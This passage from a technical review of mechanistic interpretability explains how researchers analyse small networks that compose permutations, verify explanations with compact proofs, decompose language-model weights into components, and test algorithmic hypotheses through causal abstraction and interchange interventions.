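The accounts do disagree about whether the computation has ordered stages. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages, in which the model first produces a helix for a+b and later neurons then use it. When they replaced the model's state at the last position, a nine-term helix for a+b worked better in some layers of GPT-J than a general-purpose summary with 27 terms. This is evidence for an intermediate result in GPT-J. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the helix method may be one of several that a model runs side by side.

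## Permutation groups: rival explanations tested by proofs about the weights

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects, and doing two permutations in a row gives a third. Researchers have trained small networks to compute the third from the first two. Two teams analysed networks with the same design and the same task but disagreed about which algorithm the networks used, much as others did over the Clock and the Pizza. A third team then tried to settle the disagreement by proving theorems about the weights.

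### Permutations of three cups

Take three cups, A, B and C, in positions 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to rearrange them:

| Permutation | A B C becomes | Sign | Effect on a triangle | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | A B C | +1 | None | 2 |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C | −1 | Reflection | 0 |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | A C B | −1 | Reflection | 0 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A | −1 | Reflection | 0 |
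| Move each cup right | C A B | +1 | Turn by 120° | −1 |
| Move each cup left | B C A | +1 | Turn by 120° | −1 |

These six permutations form a group, called S₃. Carrying out any two in succession gives one of the six, one changes nothing, and each has one that undoes it. Mathematicians write xy for "carry out y, then x". The order matters, unlike in addition. Swapping positions 2 and 3 and then positions 1 and 2 turns A B C into C A B, while doing the swaps in the reverse order gives B C A.

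The two permutations that leave C in position 3 form a smaller group, called a subgroup. If we follow each of them by swapping positions 1 and 3, we get C B A and C A B, which both have C in position 1. The set we get by following every permutation in a subgroup with the same extra permutation is called a coset. This subgroup has three cosets, one for each position where C can end up. If we apply the extra permutation first instead, each coset contains the permutations that put a particular cup in position 3.

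A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. For S₃, we can put the three positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then turns or reflects the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes that movement. This representation is irreducible, which means it does not split into smaller ones. The sign is another irreducible representation. Its matrix is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The trace in the table is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of the 2×2 matrix, and it is largest for the permutation that changes nothing.

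The networks mostly worked with S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible questions. The counterpart of the triangle is a figure in four dimensions with five evenly spaced corners, and its matrices make up what mathematicians call the standard representation. The networks had a single layer of neurons, usually 128 of them. Given permutations x and y, a network assigns each candidate answer z the logit

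f(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each neuron i therefore has three lists of 120 numbers, computed from the weights: a left value lᵢ for each x, a right value rᵢ for each y, and an output weight uᵢ for each z. The term c(z) is a constant for each answer. Explaining the network means explaining the pattern in these lists.

### Two accounts of the same networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. On this account, the input weights look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of some representation ρ, and the neurons multiply them to get ρ(xy). The output weights then score each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Addition on a clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations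 and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the quantity that Nanda and colleagues found in their network's logits.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Seven neurons used only the sign representation, 119 used only the standard one, and 2 never activated. When they deleted the part of the activations that matched the standard ρ(xy), the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. However, that part made up only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. Most of the rest matched ρ(x) or ρ(y) alone. They worked out how neurons multiply two signs, but not how they multiply two larger matrices, so their account has a gap at the same step as the original account of modular addition.

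Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the set-up and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the signs. They noticed instead that a typical neuron's left and right values were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. An example with three cups shows how this could help. Suppose a neuron's job is to detect whether xy moves cup C to position 1. The permutation y first puts C in some position, and x must then move the cup in that position to position 1. Let the neuron have these values:

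- A left value of 1, 0 or −1 if x fills position 1 from position 1, 2 or 3.
- A right value of −1, 0 or 1 if y puts C in position 1, 2 or 3.

The two values cancel exactly when C ends up in position 1. If the neuron activates, C must be somewhere else, and the output weights can favour the answers that put it there. One of the S₅ neurons that Stander and colleagues describe works the same way with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. With five cups and five positions, there are 25 questions about whether a given cup ends up in a given position, and the answers to all of them identify the permutation.

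Finding traces in the logits does not show which account is correct. In the table above, the trace is always one less than the number of cups that stay in place, so ranking answers by trace is the same as ranking them by how many cups they put in the same position as xy does. Stander and colleagues proved a more general result and concluded that the logits would match the traces even if the network only counted shared cosets.

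The two accounts also group neurons differently. Neurons that track cup 1 and cup 2 can both belong to the standard representation but use the cosets of different subgroups. Conversely, Stander and colleagues found neurons that used the same subgroup, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, but belonged to one representation in some training runs and to another in others. They argued that the network itself follows the cosets, since output weights had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons for the same coset and about zero between neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type.

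### Vectors that the permutations rearrange

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how they relate to one another. For S₃, each of the six matrices permutes the three arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Wu and colleagues found sets of vectors with this property in the weights of trained networks. In the networks trained on S₅, the simplest set was the five arrows to the corners of the four-dimensional figure.

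Each neuron is associated with two arrows from the set, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share one further vector, a. Apart from scaling, the three lists are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a

r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′

u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

where the dot measures how far one vector extends along another. The left value is therefore the extent along a of whichever arrow x moves to b. The right value is minus the extent along a of the arrow to which y moves b′. If xy moves b′ to b, these are the same arrow and the values cancel. This reproduces the coset neuron above, with b′ as the corner where C starts, b as corner 1, and a chosen so that the three arrows extend 1, 0 and −1 along it. The coset account had left open which values a neuron should assign to its cosets, and the vector a supplies them.

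The output weight for S₃ is −1 if z moves b′ to b and +½ if it does not. An active neuron therefore lowers the logit of every answer that makes one particular move and raises the others by half as much. No active neuron lowers the logit of the right answer, because the left and right values cancel in every neuron that could. If z is wrong, at least one active neuron lowers its logit. To see why, take for each arrow b′ the neuron with weight −1 for the move z makes with b′. Over the three arrows, the sums of these neurons' left and right values add up to zero, since each arrow appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If z is wrong, the sums are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and that neuron activates. When x and y both change nothing, for example, the nine neurons give the right answer a logit of 2, two of the swaps ½ each, and the remaining three permutations −1 each.

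The total depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so every other x and y gives the same six logits, assigned to different answers. Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer has the highest logit for certain representations, including the standard one.

They also worked out how the vector-set description relates to the earlier ones. A neuron's list of left or right values fits it if and only if the list is constant on the cosets of some subgroup and belongs to a single irreducible representation. Neither condition implies the other. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to the three positions of cup C gives a list that is constant on cosets, but its average is not zero, so it does not belong to the triangle representation alone. The list of traces belongs to that representation but is not constant on cosets, because only the permutation that changes nothing has a trace of 2, and no coset contains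 that permutation alone.

The vectors also explain why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The other representation multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. The smallest vector set for the standard representation has 5 members and needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. The smallest set for the other has 10 members and needs 100 neurons. Networks learned representations more often when their smallest vector sets were smaller, rather than when their dimensions were lower.

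### Explanations as proofs

Every network already has one complete translation into statements about its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the straightforward explanation. It is a record of every step the network computes on a given input, and it formally proves what the network outputs for that input. Records for all 14,400 questions would prove the network's exact accuracy, even if the network had memorised the answers. But these records aren't compressed, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation must be shorter than what it explains. They add that brevity isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it.

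A compact proof turns this into a measurement. Wu and colleagues wrote a program, which they call a verifier, that receives a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a percentage. The network's true accuracy is guaranteed to be at least that high, whatever the explanation claims. A false explanation can only make the guarantee weaker. The verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
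2. It finds the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds every other. Because the vector-set circuit is symmetric, one question is enough.
3. For each of the 14,400 questions, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the questions for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer those correctly.

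The third step answers the clock example's question of how round a circle must be before we can say that a network adds by rotation. Here the weights may deviate from the equations as long as the deviation provably can't change the network's answer. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes the method as testing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. An explanation that fits the weights loosely gives a weak guarantee, and one that compresses them little gives a slow proof.

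Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every question took 2.20 seconds on average, while the vector-set verifier took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the vectors. For 45% of the networks, the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Their verifier for the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. That account requires only that a neuron's output weights be smaller on one coset than elsewhere, so the verifier had to assume the worst case for everything else. They did not build a verifier for the representation account, which leaves the multiplication step unspecified.

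### When the proof fails

The vector-set guarantees were mostly either close to 100% or zero, although nearly all the networks answered every question correctly. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two kinds of departure from their equations. In some networks, the vector a differed from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs of arrows had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a network approximates the full sum from a sample of its terms, but they do not fully understand how it gets its answers right. One or both departures occurred in 45% of the networks, and the average guarantee for the rest was 91.7%. The departures were more common in networks trained on some other groups. Among those trained on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five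 objects, 78% had at least one.

The bridge principle therefore holds in only one direction. Any network whose weights come close enough to satisfying the equations composes permutations correctly, but a network with the same design and training questions can also do so without satisfying them. All 100 networks met the conditions that the two earlier teams had identified, so checking only those conditions would not have revealed that about half of them differ from the rest in how their neurons combine.

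The coset account's guarantee was zero every time, but Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the account is refuted. The verifier is only one way of turning an informal explanation into a theorem, and they accept that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A guarantee of zero can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that nobody has found the right proof. The coset account seems best described as incomplete, because the vector-set account keeps the cosets and adds what was missing.

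Experiments on the network have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering their networks in several ways. Reversing the sign of only the left or only the right values reduced accuracy to 0%, but accuracy stayed at 100% when both were reversed, as expected if the two have to cancel. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that added modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so those networks can't be using cosets in Stander and colleagues' sense (the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues described are a looser notion). Every test still came out in the same direction as before. Passing these tests therefore did little to distinguish the coset account from others, though failing one would have counted heavily against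 it.

A successful proof is stronger evidence, but only about the quantity it bounds. Wu and colleagues' guarantees concern accuracy. When they adapted the method to the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is, they got no meaningful bounds. A tight guarantee also does not rule out another description of the weights that would yield an equally short proof.

### Larger networks

The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no other neurons, to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different extents, and compared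 the guarantees with the number of arithmetic operations needed:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes sixteen times less computation than the second, and its guarantee is another twenty-five points lower. The guarantees weaken because the explanation does not cover everything in the weights, and what remains looks like noise. This noise hardly affects the network's answers in practice, but a proof has to allow for errors in different parts of the network all pushing in the worst direction at once, and this allowance grows quickly with the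 number of parts.

That problem has so far kept the method from working on whole language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct proofs without writing each by hand, and applies it to small models, chiefly one with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activations at many layers as combinations of a few features from a shared list. The proof tracks the error in this description from layer to layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and it adds new error wherever several features affect the same neuron. The resulting guarantee is informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

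The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total contribution on average. The penalty raised this to 80% but increased the error in reconstructing the activations by about a fifth. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the performance achieved with all the features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The proofs for the whole model are still not feasible, partly because a crosscoder lists the features present at each layer but doesn't describe how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's.

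## Splitting a network's weights into separate components

Like crosscoders, much of the research called mechanistic describes activations but not how the weights produce them. For example, a direction that carries the angle for 7 plus 8 could be present in a network that runs the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table.

Researchers often try to fill this gap with a transcoder, a second network that imitates a layer of neurons using many more units, only a few of which are active on any input. These units are easier to interpret than the original neurons, so researchers trace circuits through them instead. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such methods treat each layer's weights as a black box, using only the layer's inputs and outputs. Olah (2025) warned in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder may produce the same outputs as the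 original layer by a different computation, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a small model that computes true-or-false logic through known circuits. The transcoders matched the model's behaviour but replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that describing the weights neuron by neuron would be accurate but needlessly long, and that neurons often have no single role. One job can also involve several neurons or attention heads. For example, they suggest that a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers.

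### Components that add up to the network

Braun and colleagues instead look for mechanisms in the weights as a whole. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ*, and write it as a sum of components:

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has a number for every weight in the network, though many can be zero. A weight of 0.8 might be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.3 from another, so a single neuron can be part of several mechanisms.

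There are infinitely many ways to split a list of numbers like this. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method that Braun and colleagues propose, chooses among them by minimising a weighted sum of three losses. The first, faithfulness, requires the components to add up to the original weights:

L_faithfulness = mean of (θ* − ΣP_c)²

The second, minimality, requires that few components be needed on any one input x. The method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, adds up only the k highest-ranked components to get a reduced set of weights κ(x), and measures how far the output moves:

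L_minimality = D(f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)))

The third, simplicity, concerns what each component contains. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations it receives and writes one direction in those it produces. The singular values λ are the strengths of these pieces. For the components in use, the method penalises

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|^p, with p between 0 and 1

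Because p is below 1, the penalty is smaller for one strong piece than for several weak ones with the same total strength. Braun and colleagues consider components that meet all three requirements to be the network's mechanisms. Their definition is in terms of weights, without referring to algorithms.

### Five inputs in two dimensions

They tested the method on a network small enough for them to say in advance what the components should be. It receives five numbers, most of them zero, compresses them into two, and tries to restore the original five:

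x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has five columns of two numbers each, so each input has its own arrow in a plane. After training, the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose that they have length 1 and that only the first input is on, with a value of 1. The two numbers in the middle are then the coordinates of the first arrow. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far this arrow extends along each of the five, which is 1 for itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If b subtracts 0.31 from each, the ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first output and zero for the rest. (Longer arrows would bring the 0.69 closer to 1.)

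Deleting the other four columns of W gives the same answer, so this input needs only the first column. The obvious components are the five columns, each of rank one. Singular value decomposition, the standard way of breaking up a matrix, can find at most two components because the columns lie in a plane.

The method recovered the five columns with almost exactly the right directions (average cosine 0.998), but made them about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, the average cosine was 0.996 and the columns were 6.5% too short. Braun and colleagues chose the columns as the right answer partly because they satisfy the three requirements, so this result mainly shows that training can find components that meet those requirements. It is weaker evidence that the requirements describe mechanisms, although the columns do correspond to the five inputs that define the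 task.

### Random deletions

The method was expensive, since every component was as large as the network, and it worked only if researchers chose k well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents and left the grouping of these into full components for later. They also replaced the ranking with a learned estimate of causal importance, g, which is 1 if an input needs the subcomponent and 0 if it doesn't. During training, they multiplied each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. An important subcomponent therefore stayed intact, while an unimportant one could shrink by any amount, and the output was supposed to stay the same whatever numbers came up. The full loss is

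L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_all + β₂L_layer + β₃Σ|g|^p

where L_all measures the change in output when the random numbers apply to every matrix at once, and L_layer does the same for one matrix at a time. The last term discourages the method from labelling everything important.

The decomposition of the pentagon network started with 20 subcomponents. Five matched the columns of W, with lengths within 1% on average, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

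Bushnaq and colleagues also re-examined a network that applies the function x + ReLU(x) to 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. The earlier and newer methods both split its first weight matrix into 100 components, one for each input. The earlier method had also split the second matrix into about 100 components, but the new one found a single component of rank 50 that carries the output of all the neurons. The researchers concluded that the earlier result for the second matrix was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They had originally been unsure which result to expect, so they were using the new method to decide what the right components of this matrix were.

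### A language model with 67 million weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a whole language model. Their model has four layers with six attention heads each. They split all its weight matrices except those that turn words into activations and activations back into words.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds two main terms to the loss. One guards against a cheat, in which each training text gets its own made-up component that happens to produce the right output. Together, these components would amount to a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Such components would interfere with each other if several were present at once, so the method requires the output to survive any combination of deletions among the unimportant subcomponents. Random deletions rarely hit on the worst combination,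 so an adversary searches for it during training. The other new term is

Σ s log₂(1 + s)

where s is roughly the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a batch on which a subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is important on 400 tokens adds about 3,460, while two that are important on 200 tokens each add about 3,060 together. This favours splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

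The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text when they kept different amounts of it, and how much of its original training it would have needed to do equally well:

| Weights kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
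| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The increase in loss is larger than it looks, because the last row describes a model that had completed only about an eighth of its training. The adversary did far more damage, which shows that deleting the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can ruin the output. On a scale where zero means unchanged predictions, the predictions moved by 0.83 after 20 rounds of search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

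Even so, VPD's subcomponents depended less on their training conditions than transcoders did. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one set of transcoders together, so that each received the slightly wrong activations produced by the ones before it. At best, these transcoders raised the model's loss by 0.32. When each received the original model's correct activations instead, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2, because the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original model does not do. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. The best transcoders still did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for.

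The decomposition also shows how attention heads can be the wrong units, because heads can share a job and also have others. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier one, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. In several second-layer heads, the same query and key subcomponents match most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had strongly attended to them. Researchers would normally credit this behaviour to a single "previous token head". One head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, but it also attends to earlier punctuation and line breaks, using the same query subcomponent with a different key subcomponent.

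### Components and steps

That query subcomponent takes part in two behaviours, so the closest thing to a step in either is its pairing with a particular key subcomponent, rather than the query subcomponent alone.

One step can also involve several overlapping parts. The model detects phrases such as "it is" and "there is" with a query subcomponent that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. This can match one key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and sometimes "it", so both contribute to detecting "it is". (The detector is crude, and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.)

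Sometimes the division between parts is arbitrary. In a variant of the pentagon network from 2025, an extra matrix copies the two middle numbers unchanged. This matrix has rank two, so it needs two subcomponents. But for any two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1,

uuᵀ + vvᵀ = I

where I is the copying matrix. One subcomponent could copy the horizontal direction and the other the vertical, or they could use any other perpendicular pair. Only their sum describes something the network does.

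Researchers therefore have to group subcomponents, and must choose how to measure their similarity. VPD groups those that tend to be important at the same token, so it can fail to join a query and a key that work together from different tokens. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, changed only the similarity measure. Grouping subcomponents that are active together recovered the known mechanisms of a small network, while the measure Mayner had expected to work best did not.

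A decomposition of the clock network might not contain its circle. The weights that place the hours on the circle have one column for each hour, and each number uses only its own column. As in the pentagon network, the requirements would favour a separate component for each column. Each of the twelve components would give one hour's position, and the circle would exist only in their arrangement. A table that put the hours at random positions would split up in the same way, so the list of components for this matrix would not show whether the network uses rotation or lookup.

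Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explained their language model's computation. Their graphs record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but not the function that turns the first one's output into the second one's, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

### How much the penalty decides

In the network with 100 inputs, the decomposition depended on β₃, the weight on the importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too low in their 2025 experiments, several subcomponents of the first matrix responded to each input. When they set it too high, the method split the second matrix into about 100 parts instead of keeping it as one component. They could reject the low setting because it used more subcomponents than necessary, and the high one because it made the output less accurate. In their 2026 paper, they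 attribute the splitting at high settings largely to a technical fault that let the method multiply subcomponents by negative numbers.

The method found a fairly stable number of subcomponents in the language model. Allowing eight times as many hardly changed how many it used, and only 2.7% of those in the smallest decomposition had more than one counterpart in the largest. With transcoders, an eightfold increase in size gave 57% of the units more than one counterpart. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) mentions such splitting as one reason methods based on activations don't yet provide a canonical way to divide a model into mechanisms.

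The parts themselves were less consistent across runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. On a scale where 1 means identical, matched subcomponents scored 0.52 for the directions they read, 0.48 for the directions they write, and 0.28 for the two combined. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01 on the combined measure. Transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, scored 0.81. The developers reply that there may be no single correct decomposition, because many different sets of components could be equally faithful to the same network. They value faithfulness more than repeatability. If they are right, a claim that the model contains a particular subcomponent is partly a claim about the run that found it.

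They also admit that they have no principled measure of simplicity. Their penalties favour short descriptions of the weights in use, which is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. They argue against requiring complete robustness to an adversary's deletions, and suggest requiring robustness only to deletions that researchers might realistically make, though they don't know how much robustness that would be. Their reason is that when a network packs many circuits into few neurons, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and most of this noise cancels out. An adversary could delete only the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up and changes the output.

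Editing offers a more practical test. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately picked a behaviour that seemed to depend on few subcomponents, completing emoticons. They changed the direction that one subcomponent involved in it writes, which made the model more likely to finish emoticons with the letter "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticon but more elsewhere.

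Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single weight matrices from larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For VPD, the success rate was 37% in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. They suggest that VPD performs poorly in deep models because it evaluates a component mainly by the model's final output, many layers later.

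Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each component to a feature in the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output. They argue that this is necessary because a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. However, their loss doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so Olah's warning about imitations that work differently from the original may apply to their method too.

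## Mapping algorithms onto language models, including untrained ones

Methods that decompose a network start from its weights and don't establish which algorithm, if any, the resulting parts carry out. In causal abstraction, a researcher first proposes an algorithm, then looks for internal states of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables when the researcher changes them. Causal abstraction is the leading formal bridge principle for "implements algorithm A", and researchers have applied it to language models with billions of weights, which are far too large for compact proofs. But the search can succeed too easily. In 2025, researchers reported perfect matches between an algorithm and untrained language models.

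### Transplanting a subtotal

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, could compute a subtotal, S = a + b, and then S + c. To treat this algorithm as a causal model, we list its variables and give a rule for computing each one from the others. The rules also determine what the output would be if we overrode a variable and let the rest of the calculation continue.

An interchange intervention overrides a variable with the value it has on a different input. The input that supplies the value is the source, and the input that receives it is the base:

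| Run | a, b, c | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Base with the source's S | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 12 |

To test the network, a researcher does the same to its activations. They run it on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the activations that are supposed to hold S. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, paste in the copied activations, and let the later layers finish. If those activations do hold S, the network should answer 12, which isn't the correct sum for either input.

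One pair of inputs proves little, and this pair proves less than it seems to. A network that first computed b + c would also answer 12 after a transplant of its own subtotal, because 1 + 11 is 12. With 4, 5 and 9 as the source, the predictions differ. S is still 9, so the first algorithm predicts 12, while the second predicts 1 + 14, or 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

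IIA = pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the transplant ÷ all pairs tested

The underlying definition is stricter. It requires a translation τ from the network's states to values of the algorithm's variables, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

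τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a network whose weights they chose by hand. Its task, which psychologists have set for chimpanzees and small children, is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does. The algorithm computes B₁ (do the first two objects match?) and B₂ (do the last two?), and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ agree. With each object coded as 0 or 1, the network's first layer has four neurons:

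ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two neurons are both zero if x₁ equals x₂, and otherwise one of them is positive. The translation therefore counts B₁ as true when these two neurons have equal activations, and it does the same for B₂ with the other two neurons. Later layers compare the results. Each variable has its own neurons, and it is clear from the weights why those neurons carry it.

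### Finding the variables in a trained network

Training rarely produces such a neat arrangement. Geiger and colleagues recount that in a network trained on a version of this task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that carried B₁ and B₂, but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations.

This kind of rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations h as a new list of equally many numbers, in which each variable has its own slot. To transplant S, one applies φ to the base's and the source's activations, copies the source's slot for S into the base's list, and then undoes φ:

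h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the slot for S taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search is the usual way to find such a map. In its standard form φ is a rotation, and the slot consists of k directions at right angles to one another. If these directions are the rows of a matrix R, the transplant becomes

h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

This replaces the base's values along the k directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. The search starts from arbitrary directions. For many pairs of base and source, it compares the network's output after the transplant with the output the algorithm predicts, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure IIA on held-out pairs. The algorithm supplies the target answers throughout, so the search is optimized to confirm the hypothesis.

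Restricting φ to rotations assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network keeps each piece of information in a linear subspace of its activations, such as a line or a plane. The circle in a clock network fits this hypothesis because it lies in a plane. There is some reason to expect linear representations, since the weighted sums in each layer can easily read information stored this way. But networks also apply non-linear functions, so the hypothesis isn't guaranteed to hold. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly.

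Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the subtotal test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers a, b and c, each from 1 to 10, without error. Up to layer 4, they could transplant each number separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could transplant only the complete sum. In the layers between, the subtotal a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and has no access to c when it processes b, but no subtotal fitted perfectly. They concluded that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs, and proposed applying each algorithm only to the inputs it fits, which lets a researcher raise the accuracy by explaining fewer inputs.

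One hypothesis did score perfectly in every layer. It was that the model has a single internal variable, the sum of all three numbers, which it then outputs. This hypothesis has no intermediate steps that could be wrong, and it would be true of almost any network that gets the sums right. How informative a perfect IIA is therefore depends on the algorithm being tested.

### What an unrestricted map can do

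If a variable might be encoded non-linearly, it seems reasonable to let φ be non-linear too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, the test no longer excludes anything. Given a network that solves a task, and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect match under interchange interventions. Their proof needs five assumptions:

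- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

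None of these conditions is very hard for a language model to meet. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights. The third can fail because some models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

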